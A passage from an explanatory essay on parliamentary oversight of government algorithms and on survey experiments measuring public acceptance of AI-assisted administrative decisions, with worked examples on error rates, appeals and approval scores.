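The first is a stated objective, specific enough that the agency could fail to meet it. "Reduce fraud" is too vague. If the objective is to "recover at least €3 million a year while investigating no more than five honest families for each one that cheats", members can check whether the agency has met it and argue about whether the limit of five is acceptable.

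Parliament also needs error rates for different groups, measured by rechecking random samples of cases. A single sample of the whole population will usually include too few cases from smaller groups. In a sample of 400 refusals, a group that makes up a tenth of all refusals will account for about 40. If three of those 40 are wrong, the group's true error rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 percent. Even with 400 refusals from each of two groups, a difference between error rates of 8 and 12 percent could be due to chance. An agency that reports no significant difference between groups should therefore state the smallest difference its sample could reliably have detected.

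Appeal results should include the reason for each reversal, since the success rate alone reveals little. If members of parliament can see that the same outdated file caused sixty reversals, they know what to ask the minister.

The costs should include what the agency spends on investigators, appeals and refunds as well as on software. Suppose a program recovers €5 million a year and costs €2 million to run. If investigators cost another €1.5 million and appeals and refunds €1 million, the net gain is €500,000, not counting the lost time and worry of honest people who are investigated. Members can then ask whether simpler checks would achieve as much.

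Finally, the authorisation should have an expiry date, so that the government needs a majority to continue the system, rather than opponents needing one to stop it. If the SyRI law had expired after three years, the minister would have had to defend the system in parliament at the start of 2017, more than a year before anyone sued.

Expiry dates can become a formality. The US Congress renewed a disputed surveillance power, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, but each deadline forced a debate. To make such debates worthwhile, the agency using the software should publish its evidence several months beforehand. The law should ensure that only the use of the software lapses, so that people keep receiving their benefits while staff take over the work.

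### When parliament is too busy or too loyal

No parliamentary committee could examine all 409 systems on Canada's register, but many of them only translate documents or answer staff questions. If 30 were serious enough to need parliament's approval and each authorisation lasted three years, a committee would review about ten a year. Members without the technical skill to assess a system could rely on the audit office to test the data and explain the results, then judge whether the system is worth its costs. The office would need more auditors, and their budget should come from parliament instead of the agencies they examine.

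Party loyalty is harder to deal with than lack of time, because a government with a majority can usually renew a bad but lawful system whatever the evidence. Some members of parliament may approve of a system because it targets people they distrust.

One safeguard is to let a parliamentary minority start an investigation. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can require it to set up a committee of inquiry. An audit office that chooses its own subjects can also investigate without the majority's permission, and organisations can go to court when parliament refuses to act. Courts can fail too, as Dutch courts did for years in the benefits scandal, so it would be unwise to rely on only one of these routes.

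## Finding out whether the public accepts the decisions

Governments often cite public approval when defending a disputed system. Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy, but the results depend a good deal on the method.

| Method | What people do | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette experiment | Read a short description whose details differ at random between readers | Whether a detail changes people's opinion | How they would react to a real decision about themselves |
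| Conjoint experiment | Choose repeatedly between two systems whose features vary at random | How much each feature counts compared with the others | Whether they would accept either system |
| Trust survey | Say how far they trust an institution | How opinion differs between groups and over time | What caused a change |
| Behaviour | Complain, appeal, comply or stay away | What people do when it costs them something | Why they do it |

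It is hard to tell from people's behaviour whether they accept a decision. Someone in Michigan who didn't protest against a finding of fraud may never have seen the notice. People also use systems they object to. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) surveyed 1,919 American job seekers. About 8 percent doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it. Someone who needs a state benefit has even less choice than a job seeker, because there is only one place to apply.

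### Two experiments from 2019

In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read about how the EU divides its annual budget. They all saw the same pie chart of spending. Some read that politicians had made the decision, others that an algorithm had made it, and the rest that politicians had approved an algorithm's proposal.

Politicians deciding alone scored only 1.9 out of 5 for letting citizens take part and have an influence. Politicians who used an algorithm scored about a quarter of a point lower, and the algorithm alone scored about half a point lower. On the fairness of the process and the quality of the result, politicians scored about the same with or without an algorithm's proposal, while the algorithm alone scored lower. A survey that asked only about fairness would therefore have missed that people felt citizens had less of a say even when the algorithm only advised. The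 panel consisted of unpaid volunteers, so the scores may not match those of the German public.

That December, in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between systems for issuing work visas and parking permits. Accuracy of 99 percent instead of 80 percent made people 11 to 18 percentage points more likely to choose a system, depending on the permit. A cost of £100 per application instead of £10 made them 8 points less likely to choose a visa system and 18 points less likely to choose a parking system. Removing the right to appeal made them 9 to 12 points less likely to choose a system. Having administrators make 75 percent of the decision, instead of none of it, made them only 1 to 4 points more likely to choose it.

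These figures depend on the options the researchers offered. A system that is right 80 percent of the time gets one application in five wrong. If the least accurate system offered had been right 95 percent of the time, accuracy would probably have mattered less.

The figures also don't measure how many people prefer each kind of system. Suppose 60 people out of 100 lean slightly towards automated systems and choose them in 55 percent of comparisons. The other 40 strongly prefer systems with a human and choose them in 90 percent. Systems with a human then win 63 percent of all comparisons, although most people lean towards automated ones.

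### Approving of a human who changes little

Human involvement mattered far more to the American job seekers. Having a human make the decision, instead of AI alone, made them 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30 to 10 percent had about the same effect.

The wording may explain part of the difference. In the British experiment, an administrator processed every application, even when the algorithm made 100 percent of the decision. Some of the hiring systems involved no human. The job seekers were also judging systems that might reject them, whereas few of the British respondents would ever need a British visa.

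Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested degrees of human involvement more directly. They recruited 1,598 Americans online, who read about police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Each person saw one of four procedures and rated its fairness from 1 to 7:

| Procedure | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| The official always studies the case as well as the computer's assessment | 5.20 |
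| The official decides without a computer | 4.89 |
| The official usually relies on the computer alone | 4.84 |
| The computer decides and nobody can overrule it | 4.64 |

People valued an official who studied every case. But they rated an official who usually followed the computer about as fair as one who did all the work, and significantly fairer than a computer deciding alone. The difference of 0.05 between the two middle procedures could easily be due to chance, although the data don't rule out a real difference of about 0.2.

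These participants knew how little the official did, but members of the public are rarely told so frankly. For example, a letter can truthfully say that "an official made the final decision" even if the official never opened the file.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also found that people liked the most thorough procedure largely because they thought it was more accurate. Nobody had told them how accurate each procedure was. Officials who review an algorithm's results can introduce as many errors as they remove, so a government could win approval for a human check that makes its decisions worse.

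### More trust, less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,201 people in the UK descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Trust in government averaged 3.71 on a seven-point scale when AI was described as doing the work quickly and cheaply, compared with 3.21 when people did it. But the feeling of having lost control over government decisions also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5, which a ministry that asked only about trust would have missed.

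The gain in trust may come more from better service than from AI. In the welfare description, officials often took four to six weeks to decide on an application, while AI took days. Respondents might have been just as pleased with a government that hired enough staff to decide in days.

Other respondents read about the same benefits together with a serious drawback. In one version, decisions were hard to challenge. In another, the state could no longer manage without the software, and in a third, nobody knew how the software reached its results. In all three, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. About two thirds of these respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

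Wuttke and colleagues conclude that the early success of AI in government may lead to its failure, because early gains lead to wider use and people then discover the drawbacks. The experiment shows that learning about such drawbacks can change people's opinions, but it does not show that the public will learn about them.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about appeals than it seems. The description of hard-to-challenge tax decisions included mass redundancies, officials who had become "a mere rubber stamp", and objections that went first to the same AI. People may have disliked any of these. No version described AI with a good appeals process, so the experiment cannot show whether one would restore people's sense of control.

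### What people want from an appeal

The hiring experiment varied the right to appeal separately from other features. Human review after a rejection made job seekers 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system. They chose systems with it in about 58 percent of comparisons and systems without it in about 42 percent.

Wang and colleagues found that people valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. Any difference was probably smaller than three points. If people want appeals to correct mistakes, they should value them more when a system makes more mistakes. The researchers think people may value an appeal partly because it treats them with respect. But they admit that people may also have doubted that appeals would work in a bad system, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its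 stated error rate suggested.

The job seekers learned that a review was available, but not whether reviews ever changed a result. On this evidence, an appeals office that rejects every appeal could earn as much approval as a good one, at least until people hear about its record. An independent audit for bias added only 7 points, although an audit can reveal unfair patterns that no single appeal would. Public approval is therefore an unreliable guide to which safeguards protect people.

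Explanations raise a similar problem. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), a study of 4,250 people in three scenarios involving public decisions, found that giving reasons made a decision seem fairer whether a human or a machine had made it. That is a good argument for giving reasons, but a reason can make a refusal seem fair without giving the person any ground for appeal.

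### Control of the agenda has hardly been tested

Of Cavaliere and Romeo's conditions, control of the agenda has the least experimental evidence. The closest test is part of a German experiment with 1,850 people, run in February 2025 and reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025). The experiment covered 12 tasks in public deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts and identifying topics for discussion. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, three done by AI and three by human moderators.

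On a seven-point scale, people were 0.3 points less interested in taking part when AI did the task, and they rated the quality of the deliberation about 0.3 points lower. The difference was small or absent among people who saw large benefits in AI. People overall were particularly wary of AI summarising and organising arguments, which governments now use it to do, but they accepted AI fact-checking about as readily as human fact-checking.

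The experiment varied whether AI or human moderators identified the topics, but citizens did not have the final say over them in either version. To test agenda control, researchers could describe a consultation in four ways, with either residents or officials choosing the issues and either software or staff sorting the answers. If the legal scholars are right, people should mind the software less when residents choose the issues.

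The German results also suggest that surveying only participants can overstate public satisfaction. If a city announces that AI will sort the answers, residents who distrust AI may stay away, and those who take part will then be more satisfied on average than residents as a whole. The city should therefore also survey residents who did not take part.

### China's health codes

Most of this research comes from democracies, where people can reasonably hope that an official will correct a machine's mistake. *Power in the Loop* examined China's pandemic health codes, which used data about people's movements and contacts to decide who had to quarantine. Officials could also intervene in these decisions. Respondents judged quarantine decisions when they were confident that they themselves posed no risk.

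Participants were less likely to call a decision reasonable if officials had been involved than if a model had made it alone, even after controlling for trust in government. Women, ethnic minorities and people registered as rural residents were especially likely to consider full automation more legitimate, while Communist Party members more often preferred human involvement. This is probably because people with connections expect officials to help them, while others expect officials to treat them worse.

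They had reason to be suspicious. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to more than 1,300 bank customers, many of whom wanted to protest because their savings were frozen. Some respondents may have been afraid to criticise officials, but that fear would have made human involvement look better in the survey.

The same pattern can occur in a democracy. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an American experiment in which Black participants preferred a red-light camera to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black officers. Adding an official to an automated decision may therefore reassure one group and worry another. An average approval score would not show this difference.

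### Approving because the result is good

People may also support a procedure because they expect to like what it produces. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that Engel ran with two colleagues. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and were supposed to pay a 30 percent tax on it, which went to charity. They could pay extra to help choose the charity instead of leaving it to chance. The more influence they got, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax.

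This apparently strong support for participation may depend on the expected result. Most participants expected, correctly, that the others would choose charities they liked too, and Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly to get their preferred result. If so, people may stop defending a fair procedure once it goes against them.

For a public body, this means that the share of people who get what they asked for can drive its approval score. Suppose the city that gives grants to tenants at risk of falling behind with their rent surveys applicants before and after it introduces its program:

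| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a grant | 50% | 70% |
| Approval among those who get one | 80% | 78% |
| Approval among those refused | 30% | 25% |
| Approval among all applicants | 55% | 62% |

Approval has fallen in both groups, but overall approval has risen by seven points because the program grants more applications. If some of the extra grants go to people who don't qualify, part of that increase comes from the city's mistakes.

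### What to measure before and after

The city should start measuring before it introduces the program, because people cannot reliably remember later how fairly they felt treated. If it introduces the program in randomly chosen districts first, it can compare them with the rest and avoid crediting the program with the effects of, say, falling rents.

The city should report the answers of refused applicants separately. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in their approval from 30 to 25 percent, it needs about 1,250 replies from them in each survey. Some will have moved because they could not pay their rent, so the city may have to find them through advice centres.

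Each question about people's impressions needs a fact from the city's own records to go with it:

| Question for applicants | Fact to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Was the decision fair? | The error rate in a random sample of decisions |
| Who made the decision? | How long officials spend on a file and how often they change the result |
| Could you have had it changed? | How many appeals the city answers on time, and how many succeed |
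| Can people like you get the council to discuss the grants? | How many issues raised by residents the council has debated |

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that reviewing a decision adds legitimacy only if the review is "more than theatrical". The city can test its appeals process by giving ten volunteers a refusal letter for an invented applicant whose file contains a known error. If most of them cannot work out how to appeal, or nobody corrects the error, a high score on the third question means little.

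The survey can also include a small experiment. Before asking for opinions, the city tells a randomly chosen half of the respondents how the process works, for instance that officials change one result in 200 and take five months to answer an appeal. If only 40 percent of this half approve, compared with 62 percent of the other half, much of the approval depends on people not knowing these facts. The city should give the other half the same information afterwards.

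### When approval rises and so do the errors

Suppose public approval rises from 55 to 62 percent in the program's first year, but the share of refusals that are wrong rises from 6 to 9 percent, and the number of appeals unanswered after three months rises from 40 to 300.

Most applicants may have good reason to be happier. If the city now takes one week instead of six, people who qualify can pay their rent on time. But the errors harm the tenants who are wrongly refused, and other people's satisfaction doesn't reduce what the city owes them. These tenants are also a small minority of applicants, so the overall satisfaction score will barely change even if all of them are furious.

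The city should also check whether the backlog of appeals contains uncorrected errors. If 400 people appeal and the city decides only 100 cases, 20 of them in the tenant's favour, it can truthfully report that it reversed just 20 decisions. If the other 300 are similar, they contain another 60 mistakes. A fall in complaints would not be reassuring either, because people may have stopped complaining after hearing that nobody answers. The city could phone a random sample of refused applicants who did not complain to help find out whether they accepted the decision or gave up.

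Given these figures, the city should stop the program from refusing anyone without a full review by an official, clear the backlog, and publish the error rate with the approval score. Then it should repeat the survey. Even if approval falls once people know about the errors, the city will have been right to publish them, because the earlier score was based partly on people not having been told.

Approval can also fall even though errors have fallen, perhaps because a newspaper has reported an old mistake. The city then has reason to explain the program better and ask people what worries them, but not necessarily to abandon it.

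Before the program starts, the council should set limits that apply regardless of approval scores. For example, it could suspend automated refusals if more than 8 percent of them prove wrong, or if more than 5 percent of appeals are still unanswered after three months.
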